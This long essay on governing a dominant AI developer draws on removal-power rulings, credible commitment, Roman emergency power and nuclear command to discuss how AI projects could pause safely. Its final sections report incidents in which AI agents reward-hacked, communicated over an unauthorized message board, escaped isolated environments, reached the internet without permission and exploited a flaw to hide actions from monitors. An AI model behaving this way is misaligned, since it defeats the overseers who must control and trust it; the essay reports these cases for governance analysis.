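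If Posner and Vermeule are right, a dominant AI actor's charter would matter less than which people its director needed to cooperate. But a director with an obedient AI workforce would need fewer people than any president has needed, so their doubts about legal limits would apply to her better than their confidence in political limits.

Neal Katyal, another law professor, also thought Congress was failing to check the president, but wanted to rebuild the missing checks within the executive branch. His *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) recommends that departments have overlapping responsibilities and review each other's actions, that the law protect career officials from dismissal, and that agencies report to Congress. An impartial official would settle disputes between agencies. An AI developer could copy most of this by having two teams test the same model and giving an adjudicator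 a deadline for resolving their disagreements.

Overlap between departments slows decisions, and departments may defend their territory instead of the public, as the Navy did during the Cuban missile crisis. Hamilton might have called Katyal's system a council under another name. A lot depends on whether the president can dismiss the officials who disagree with him.

### Who can fire the people who object

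People who hold the unitary executive theory think the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, and so must be able to fire them. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-member agency that enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he cited none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

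She lost six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that Congress could not protect commissioners in this way and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts, relying heavily on Hamilton, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs other people to help him use it. If they can use it against his wishes, he is no longer in charge, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible. Roberts also cited a delegate at the 1787 convention who warned that a council would thwart a president if it was able and give him cover if it was weak.

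Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution lets Congress limit the causes for removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision. She thought some work, such as managing nuclear energy and chemical hazards, should depend on expertise as well as on who is in office. She acknowledged that neither she nor the majority could know whether more presidential control would bring accountability or oppression.

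Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but raised a worry much like Madison's. Congress has let these agencies make rules and decide cases as well as enforce the law, so a president who controls the agencies gains all three powers. Congress gave those powers away by simple majority, but a president could veto a bill to take them back, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

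Both sides in the ruling cite Madison. In 1789 he told Congress there might be strong reasons why the Comptroller of the Treasury should not serve at the president's pleasure, since part of the job was like a judge's. The majority answers that he actually proposed a fixed term that the president could cut short. A reviewer of an AI safety case has a similar job to the comptroller's, because she decides whether other people's evidence meets a standard.

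The ruling matters for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed safety board, which would take its authority from Congress and approve each stage of a government AI project. Approving training runs looks like executive power, so a president could probably now dismiss any member who voted no, and might not even have to appoint a replacement. Sotomayor's dissent notes that the FTC was down to two of its five commissioners. If the law required approval from only a majority of serving members, two loyal members could approve everything. Requiring four votes on a five-seat board would give the president a reason to fill empty seats, because two vacancies would stop the project.

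The majority says Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, which suggests that Congress could still protect inspectors who investigated an AI project and reported back, as long as they could not approve or block anything. The ruling does not apply to private companies, whose boards can still give a head of safety a long contract and promise not to dismiss her for objecting.

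The Court made an exception on the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five of the nine justices upheld legal protection for the governors of the central bank, who serve for 14 years. The majority reasoned that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy and pointed to two early national banks that had been independent of the president. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the president could appoint only a fifth of those banks' directors. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

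The Congressional Research Service thinks courts may look for similar precedents from the founding era when other officials claim protection. An AI safety board would have trouble finding one. Legal protection might not be enough anyway. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that presidents have other ways to pressure the central bank.

The power to fire people also does not guarantee that they obey. Kennedy could have replaced the chief of naval operations in 1962, but he still needed a way to find out where the destroyers were. A president or an AI director could win every legal argument about unified command and still run a poorly coordinated organization.

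### Why a weaker crown could borrow more

Governments keep politicians from setting interest rates partly because investors would otherwise expect them to cause inflation before an election. A president who can't set rates may therefore more easily convince people that prices will be stable. Economists call this credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to whoever made it. This suggests that not every check makes a leader weaker.

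The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which North and Weingast study in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt. Because the king had enough power to ignore his creditors, he had trouble finding new ones. After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or suspend laws, and a later act stopped the king from dismissing judges at will. North and Weingast argue that these institutions let the government commit credibly to respecting property.

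According to their figures, as *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created* reports them, government debt rose from £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million ten years later and £78 million in 1750. Meanwhile, the interest rate on that debt fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1739. If a completely safe one-year loan earned 3 percent, a lender who demanded 14 percent was acting as if there were nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing everything that year.

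Later researchers doubt that the revolution explains the fall in interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest Britain paid because lenders considered it risky stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Rates also moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. Other critics argue that the main reforms came gradually before the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, responds that the revolution was a turning point, but credits different constitutional reforms than North and Weingast do.

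The long delay suggests that lenders did not immediately trust the crown when they saw the new limits. The growth of the debt is also ambiguous evidence, because a government fighting expensive wars would try to borrow more under any constitution. Parliament could break promises too, so a lender had to consider whether the people who controlled it wanted to repay him, as well as whether the king needed its consent. The case still shows how a check could add to a government's capacity, but it suggests that the benefit may take decades to appear and depends on who exercises it.

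### A promise to pause

A leader that pauses might want a rival to slow down too, and the rival would want to know that the leader had really stopped. Suppose the rival gains one unit of safety if both slow down and loses four if it slows down while the leader secretly continues. The rival should agree only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 20 percent.

If the leader's director can restart training alone, and the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she will want to, the rival should refuse the deal. If she also needs the consent of a board that would agree to only a quarter of the betrayals she wanted, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the rival should accept. If the board would always agree with her, the chance stays at 40 percent.

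Such a promise could be worth more than a quick decision. The table again uses the example of a developer with a six-month lead. If the rival does not believe the promise, it closes the gap by 1.2 months per month of pause, as before. If it does believe the promise, it works at half speed.

| Rival's response | Usable pause if the decision takes one month | Usable pause if it takes three months |
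|---|---|---|
| Does not believe the promise | 4.2 months | 2.5 months |
| Believes it and works at half speed | 10 months | 6 months |

A leader that its rival trusts gets a longer pause than one the rival distrusts, even if the trusted leader acts more slowly. The leader may not have to act slowly at all, since the board needs power only over the decision to restart.

This comparison has limits, because a lender knows when a king misses a payment, but a rival may not know when a secret project resumes training. The rival would probably want inspections as well, and it would have to know that the board existed and was independent. Hamilton valued a single leader partly for secrecy, but a project that hid its internal workings could not use them to reassure anyone. The rival might also be right to suspect that the board, whose members come from the leading country, would willingly approve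 a betrayal.

Credibility can also help a developer race. The English crown spent much of what it borrowed on wars with France. Investors and allied governments might be more willing to give money and chips to an AI project with strong internal checks than to one under a single person's control, and the project could use those resources to move faster.

### Emergency power with a time limit

Another way to combine speed with restraint is to give someone extraordinary power for a short time. Hamilton notes in *Federalist 70* that the Roman republic often turned to a dictator when it faced invasion or civil unrest.

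In the early Roman republic, two consuls governed together, and either could block the other. In an emergency, one of them named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had no equal colleague, but he had a particular task and could serve for six months at most. The other magistrates stayed in office. The consul normally named somebody else, so the person who declared the emergency usually didn't gain the power. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks.

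Rome had dozens of dictators before 202 BC and then none for 120 years. In the later part of that period, the Senate used a vaguer decree that urged the consuls to protect the state and set no time limit. The dictatorship returned in 82 BC, after the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war. While his army controlled Rome, a law made him dictator for as long as he thought necessary, and he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. Sulla eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him within weeks.

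The six-month limit worked as long as a dictator's soldiers went home when he stepped down. By Sulla's time, soldiers depended on their generals for land and rewards, and many would follow a general against the state. In his *Discourses*, Machiavelli blamed the end of the republic not on the old dictatorship but on the habit of extending military commands, which gave generals time to win their armies' loyalty.

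If a director held emergency powers and the AI workforce obeyed only her, she would be in the position of Sulla, whose army was loyal to him rather than to Rome. It would therefore be safer to limit what the powers covered as well as how long they lasted. She might need them to cut some teams off from a dangerous model or to train a safer replacement quickly.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes to stop emergencies from dragging on by requiring a legislature to renew emergency powers every two months, first by a simple majority and then by 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. On a ten-member committee like the one in *AI 2027*, a director with six supporters could keep her powers for four months. She would then need a seventh vote. Without it, the special permissions of her AI systems would have to expire automatically.

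## What nuclear command shows about readiness and restraint

Governments with nuclear weapons want armed forces that reliably use them when ordered to and never use them without an order. Armed forces have put mechanical restraints on these weapons since the early 1960s. A permission that expires automatically restrains a leader even if nobody around her is brave enough to refuse an order.

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order and never to go off without one, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, explains why the two aims conflict. Measures that make an arsenal more reliable weaken the safeguards against accidents and unauthorized use, while extra safeguards leave the arsenal more vulnerable to a first strike.

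Suppose an officer who can launch a missile alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so without orders and a 2 percent chance of failing to act on a genuine order. If a second, independent officer has to agree, the risk of an unauthorized launch falls to one in a million, by the same arithmetic as unanimous approval. But the risk that a genuine order fails almost doubles, to about 4 percent.

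### Locks, pairs and advance permission

Positive control is the assurance that a valid order will lead to a launch, and negative control is the assurance that nobody can launch without a valid order.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A crew may have the weapon and the aircraft to deliver it, but cannot arm it until someone higher up sends the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how presidents have handled nuclear authority, quote his worry about an "individual psychotic". He was also worried about American or allied troops acting on their own in a tense moment. The locks strengthen negative control, at the risk that a code may not get through during a war. They also only buy time. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional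 NC3?*, notes that modern locks are difficult but not impossible to bypass. (NC3 is short for nuclear command, control and communications.)

The two-person rule requires at least two people who have passed a reliability check to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon, so each can see what the other is doing and refuse to take part. This is another form of negative control, and it allows one sick or frightened officer to hold up a valid order.

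Advance delegation, in which a president authorizes certain commanders beforehand to use nuclear weapons in particular circumstances, strengthens positive control. Eisenhower did this in the 1950s for emergencies such as an attack on the United States that left no time to reach him. Kennedy and Johnson gave similar permission to six or seven top commanders in case communications failed. This meant an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president, but the commanders had to judge for themselves whether the emergency had arrived.

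Better engineering can ease the conflict between readiness and restraint. Under President Truman, the main safeguard was to keep the bombs away from the military, which ruled out a quick response. Coded locks later let troops keep weapons ready while higher authorities held the codes.

### When leaders let go

Feaver distinguished two styles of nuclear command. Under assertive command, political leaders keep tight central control, so troops who lose contact with them cannot launch. Under delegative command, lower-level commanders can launch on their own, so the force still works if the leaders are dead. In Narang's terms, an assertive force is designed to fail safe and a delegative force to fail deadly.

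Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, thinks the useful question is when leaders hand over the ability to launch, since somebody in the field eventually has to fire the weapon. He adds a third type, conditional control, for states whose leaders keep tight control in peacetime but give it up early in a crisis.

| Type of command | When leaders hand over the ability to launch | Main danger |
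|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | An accident, or a commander who launches without orders |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Escalation through misunderstanding as political control weakens |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | An enemy's first strike prevents retaliation |

Arceneaux classifies Russia's and North Korea's nuclear control as conditional and China's as assertive. He considers assertive control the least likely to make a crisis worse. Under conditional control, preparing weapons for use can look to the other side like preparing an attack, and officers gain influence just as everyone becomes less certain about what is happening.

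Narang counts the United States during the Cold War as a state that delegated in peacetime, even though only the president could authorize a launch. American submarine crews were physically able to fire their missiles if they lost contact with Washington. Different people can have authority and ability in an AI project too. A director may be the only person allowed to approve a use of the model, while hundreds of engineers can run it.

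### The missing check at the top

Coded locks and the requirement that officers act in pairs restrain everyone except the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, he can ask senior officers for advice, but they must then transmit and carry out his order. He identifies himself with codes on a card, which prove who is giving the order but not that it is lawful or that he is in his right mind. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, points out that past reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers.

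The president's sole authority to order nuclear use began as a restraint. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an online history from The President and the Bomb, traces it to August 1945. Until then the decision was not the president's alone, and a 1943 agreement required British consent. Truman had gone along with the plan to bomb Japan without giving a written order. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, General Leslie Groves reported that the military could drop another bomb in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that Groves must not release it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids".

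A 1946 law gave custody of atomic bombs to a civilian commission, and Truman never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons. In September 1948 the National Security Council put in writing that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House claimed in 1950 that he had this power by law, but no statute gave it to him.

In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), Wellerstein thinks Truman was probably right to expect the military to be readier than civilians to use nuclear weapons, at least until the 1960s. Presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice in those years. Wellerstein's later book on Truman, according to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, argues that Truman's control over the bomb helped prevent its use. This supports the idea that one cautious person at the top can hold back a less cautious organization. But Truman's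 successors inherited his authority whether or not they shared his horror of the bomb, and Wellerstein suspects that today's generals may be more cautious than some presidents.

Defenders of sole authority also appeal to Hamilton. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, quotes his claim in *Federalist 74* that directing a war requires "the exercise of power by a single hand". Wellerstein takes the practical arguments more seriously. An attack might leave only minutes to respond, and if two people had to agree, an enemy could try to kill one of them. He gives little weight to constitutional arguments, since the Constitution doesn't mention nuclear weapons and people began citing it to justify an existing practice.

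Sources disagree somewhat about how absolute the president's power is. Bunk's *The President’s Weapon* says that nobody in the government or the military can countermand a launch order. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn’t Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) disputes that presidents can use the weapons however they like. Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and General John Hyten, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, said senior officers would respond to one by offering the president legal alternatives.

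Wellerstein asks why, if people are counting on the military to veto a reckless order, that veto is not a formal rule. Without such a rule, nobody can be sure that officers would refuse a reckless order or that they would obey a justified one. Officers who refused would also be overruling the civilian they are supposed to obey.

### Two men who looked for a check

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his instructor how he could know that an order "came from a sane president". According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he had assumed that something would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he also asked how he could know the order was lawful, and that the Air Force's screening was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions.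 The Air Force took him off missile training and eventually discharged him.

The Air Force discouraged such questions because, if every launch officer decided for himself whether the president was sane, an enemy might hope that enough of them would refuse to launch. Wellerstein accepts that a soldier in a missile silo is the wrong person to decide. But that leaves Hering's question of who should, and no one between that soldier and the president had a formal veto either.

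As President Nixon neared resignation in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to create a check himself by telling military officials not to act on any emergency presidential order without informing him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Kos and Gibbons note that he had no legal power to enforce this. History News Network's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* says most historians believe the story, although the Watergate expert Stanley Kutler was sceptical. If it is true, the check depended on one official's willingness to exceed his authority, and an official with worse motives could have done the same.

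Most reform proposals would leave the president free to retaliate alone but require someone else's consent before he used nuclear weapons first. One bill, reintroduced in the House in 2025, would require Congress to declare war before a first strike. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists have suggested that the next two people in the line of succession should have to agree to any launch. Under their proposal, the president could decide alone if nobody could reach those two in time. According to Arceneaux, Russia's procedures already involve the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff.

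### Dissent from below

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew was out of touch with Moscow, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought war might have begun. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready and that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him.

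Historians are unsure how close the submarine came to firing. Orlov told his story decades later, and another submarine captain from the same mission disputed it. Arkhipov's own account puts the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft were flying low and firing near it. It is unclear whether three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, as popular versions often say. Arkhipov may have had influence only because he was a senior officer who happened to be travelling on that submarine.

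On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellites signalled five American missile launches. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

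Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov single-handedly prevented a war. Soviet commanders would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack, and the radars had nothing to detect. Still, Petrov gave his superiors a correct judgement when a wrong one would have made a dangerous situation worse.

Both cases suggest that a person on the spot can catch an error that a distant leader would miss. They don't show that dissenters are usually right, because people remember these two men for being right. Petrov's reasoning could be harmful in an AI project. He decided that an alarm was false and that nobody needed to act. An engineer who wrongly made the same judgement about a warning from a training run would let a dangerous model keep training.

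### The same problem in an AI project

A dominant AI actor that hopes to pause has its own always/never problem. Its staff must always obey an order to stop, and nobody may ever steal the model, secretly retrain it, or otherwise use it without authorization.

| | Nuclear force | AI project designed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| What must always happen on a valid order | Launch | Stop |
| What must never happen without authorization | Launch | Use, copying or retraining of the model |
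| What happens if communications fail | An assertive force cannot launch | Training stops when its permit expires |
| What one person can do alone | The president can launch | The director can stop |

A nuclear force must always be able to launch on a valid order and never launch without one, so a lock that prevents an unauthorized launch can also obstruct a valid one. In an AI project, one lock can meet both requirements because they concern opposite acts: the project must always stop when ordered and never run without authorization. If chips need a current permit to run, the director can stop them by withdrawing it, and an unauthorized user without a permit cannot run them.

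This makes the problem easier for AI, but the conflict between readiness and restraint can return. A rival could attack the permit system to force the leader to stop, just as an enemy might try to cut a president off from his forces. Some models may also need to be ready at all times. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares Eisenhower's advance delegation to cyber defence, where defenders may need permission to act before anyone knows exactly when or how they will use it. An AI system with this permission could respond quickly but, like Eisenhower's commanders, would have to judge whether an emergency was real.

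A president might have only minutes to order a launch, but a training run that takes weeks to prepare can wait a day for a second signature. Copying the president's sole authority into an AI project would let the director decide alone even when there is time for someone else to approve.

Truman feared his generals and Kennedy feared rogue soldiers, so their controls restrained the people below them. The founders of a secret AI project would probably worry about spies and careless engineers, and might likewise restrict everyone's access except the director's.

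AI workers would make Hering's question more important. If they checked only that an order came from the director, they would carry out her unlawful orders too. A project that makes stopping easier than proceeding could apply the same rule to orders. AI systems and human staff would stop at once when told to, but would check that an order to proceed was lawful and approved before following it.

The checks would also have to stay in place during a crisis. A developer might require two human reviewers for every important change while its lead is comfortable, then let AI systems approve one another's work when a rival starts to catch up. This would resemble Arceneaux's conditional control. An inspector who visited during a quiet month would see strong safeguards that would be gone when the pressure to take risks was greatest.

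### Where the comparison fails

Launching a nuclear missile is a single act that requires only a few people, so a lock on the warhead can guard against it. AI development is continuous work by thousands, and a model might become more dangerous through many small changes, none of which seems to need the director's approval.

A halt also has to last. Crews carry out a launch order within minutes, but an AI developer's staff might have to obey a halt for months while rivals advance and investors complain. An engineer who obeys on the first day may quietly restart a small experiment in the tenth week.

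Warheads are also easier to guard than AI models. A government can count its warheads and find that one is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. AI agents can also get around restrictions themselves, as the agents in OpenAI's July test did with the barriers between them.

The history of who controlled nuclear war plans is a better precedent for an AI developer than the devices are. Kos and Gibbons describe how presidents had sole authority over a launch but much less control over what it would involve. When officers briefed Nixon on the war plan, the smallest option used 1,750 nuclear weapons. He asked for limited options in January 1974, but the new plan of 1976 did not include them. When civilian officials asked for details, the military told them they had no need to know. The Pentagon official Franklin Miller and his team began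 to close the gap between presidents' authority and their control only after his office took over targeting in 1985.

An AI director with sole authority to halt work might need to stop one model, cut off its internet access, or pause training while safety tests continue. If her staff had planned only for shutting down everything, she might hesitate to give any order.

Rehearsal would help reveal such gaps. In 1977 President Carter took part in a simulated missile attack, and he appears to have changed some of the procedures as a result. He also asked for the booklet of attack options to be reduced to a single sheet, because he realized he would have to use it quickly. He could only simulate the final order, since a real one would have started a war. An AI developer could give a real order to halt training, without warning, and check an hour later which computers were still training.

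## Whether leaders at the top are the ones who stop dangerous technology

A director who has rehearsed a halt still has to decide to order one, and the single-leader safety argument assumes that a few people with authority are likely to do so when the danger is real. Leaders usually sign the order that ends a large programme, but they also sign the order that expands it, so the signature alone is little evidence of where restraint comes from. It is more useful to ask who raised the question of stopping, who objected, what the leader knew, and whether people obeyed.

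### Two leaders who stopped

In 1969 the United States had a biological weapons programme with its own production plant. Congress had begun to question it, and in April Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked the White House for a review. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. The Defense and State Departments, the CIA and the president's science advisers spent about five months reviewing the options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability. Laird and the science advisers favoured giving it up, since the weapons were hard to control and a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Nixon agreed, and on 25 November announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

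Nixon made the decision to give up biological weapons, but he did not raise the question himself, and he had heard the main objection before he chose. He also thought he was giving up very little. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway.

The November order left it unclear what would happen to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army wanted to treat them as chemical weapons and keep them. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. But in 1975 Senator Frank Church's committee revealed that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of it. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, and a few others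 in one laboratory had kept it for five years despite the president's order, which Gordon argued applied only to the military.

South Africa had six nuclear weapons, and a seventh under construction, when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He had known about the programme since he was minister for energy in the early 1980s. A small group of senior officials advised him on how to dismantle the weapons, and he gave the order in February 1990. Engineers had taken the weapons apart by mid-1991, and de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993.

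South Africa's decision to dismantle its nuclear weapons is probably the best case for the claim that restraint comes from the top, but the weapons had lost much of their purpose by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its international isolation. Sceptics add that the government did not want one led by the African National Congress to inherit the bomb. There is little record of anyone objecting, but few people knew about the programme and the government shredded most of the documents. Much of what historians know comes from people who helped carry out the decision.

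De Klerk did not assume that everyone would obey, so he appointed Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor, to check the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons and report to him. International inspectors later found no sign that any weapons or material were missing. Wouter Basson, who headed the country's secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, should have destroyed its records, but in 1997 investigators found trunks full of them.

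### Two governments that went ahead

Truman kept atomic bombs away from his generals, but in 1950 he approved the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. The eight advisers who met that October, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, all advised against it. The commissioners opposed it by three to two, while the Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted to proceed.

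Truman asked his secretaries of state and defence and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. They met with him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

The objections reached the president, but the people who made them could not block him. Neither side knew that the design under discussion would not work. Calculations in 1950 cast serious doubt on it, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different method the following year. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. Enrico Fermi, one of the advisers who had called the weapon evil, helped with the research.

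In the Soviet Union, some of the pressure to develop biological weapons came from scientists. Leonid Brezhnev's government signed the treaty banning the weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat to develop them behind a civilian front. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had urged the leadership to exploit new methods for altering genes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

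Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation, and the treaty included no inspections that might have changed their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev moved to end the offensive work in 1990. By Alibek's account, his superior, who was supposed to obey the order, added a paragraph to it that told the plants to stay ready to resume production, and Gorbachev signed it.

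Nixon and de Klerk gave up weapons they thought they could do without, while Truman and Brezhnev feared what a rival might build. This suggests that leaders stop when they think they have little to lose by it. A dominant AI actor with a two-year lead might therefore find it easier to pause than today's companies do, but only if its leader believes the lead will last. In 1950 the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build one, yet Truman still thought it too risky to wait.

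### What reached OpenAI's leaders

AI companies faced similar decisions in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack in July. The company writes "we paused" without saying who decided or whether anyone argued against it. Sam Altman defended the pause in public, but this does not show that it was his idea.

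Information was slow to reach OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the evaluations resumed, the leaders who had dealt with July's outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations only on 19 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems.

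That stop came about eight weeks after the first warning. A more cautious chief executive would not have acted sooner if the warning had never reached him.

OpenAI has since clarified its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so top leaders no longer have to make the first decision to stop. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it watches.

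The next halt came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its frontier models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws they had used. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

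During an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

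There are no reports of OpenAI staff ignoring either halt, although outsiders would have had trouble finding out. The company has also made a halt depend less on staff obeying it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the shared systems that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch. Someone like the CIA's Gordon would find it harder to keep a model running at OpenAI than to keep a vial in a storeroom, but he could still copy the model to computers that the system did not control.

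In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The decision came amid a wider push within the industry to slow down (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

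### Anthropic drops one promise and pauses anyway

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued.

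The rewrite turns part of the single-leader safety argument into company policy. It also gives executives more discretion, because someone has to judge whether the lead is large enough. Recent leads have been so short that a company wanting to continue could nearly always say its lead was too small.

Anthropic nevertheless held back several kinds of work that year. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training in February after a model began looking for ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. By spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments, found problems in more than 10 percent of them, and put those back only after fixing them.

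The same month, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Specialists below the chief executive pushed for this, though they presumably needed his support to redirect so many staff.

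The checks were imperfect. Automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings and left the environments in use. In July, Anthropic discovered three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. It looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

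After the July discovery, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on 14 August it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two positions are compatible only because a company can pause some training environments and keep training the model in others.

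On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

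| Decision in 2026 | How long it lasted | What it left running |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | About a month | Testing and repair of existing environments |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Two weeks, but until 28 August for one large run | Smaller runs, which restarted first |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Several weeks, and longer for some | Other training environments |
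| OpenAI halts frontier training and internal use, September | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Nearly two months, until its successor came out | Training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

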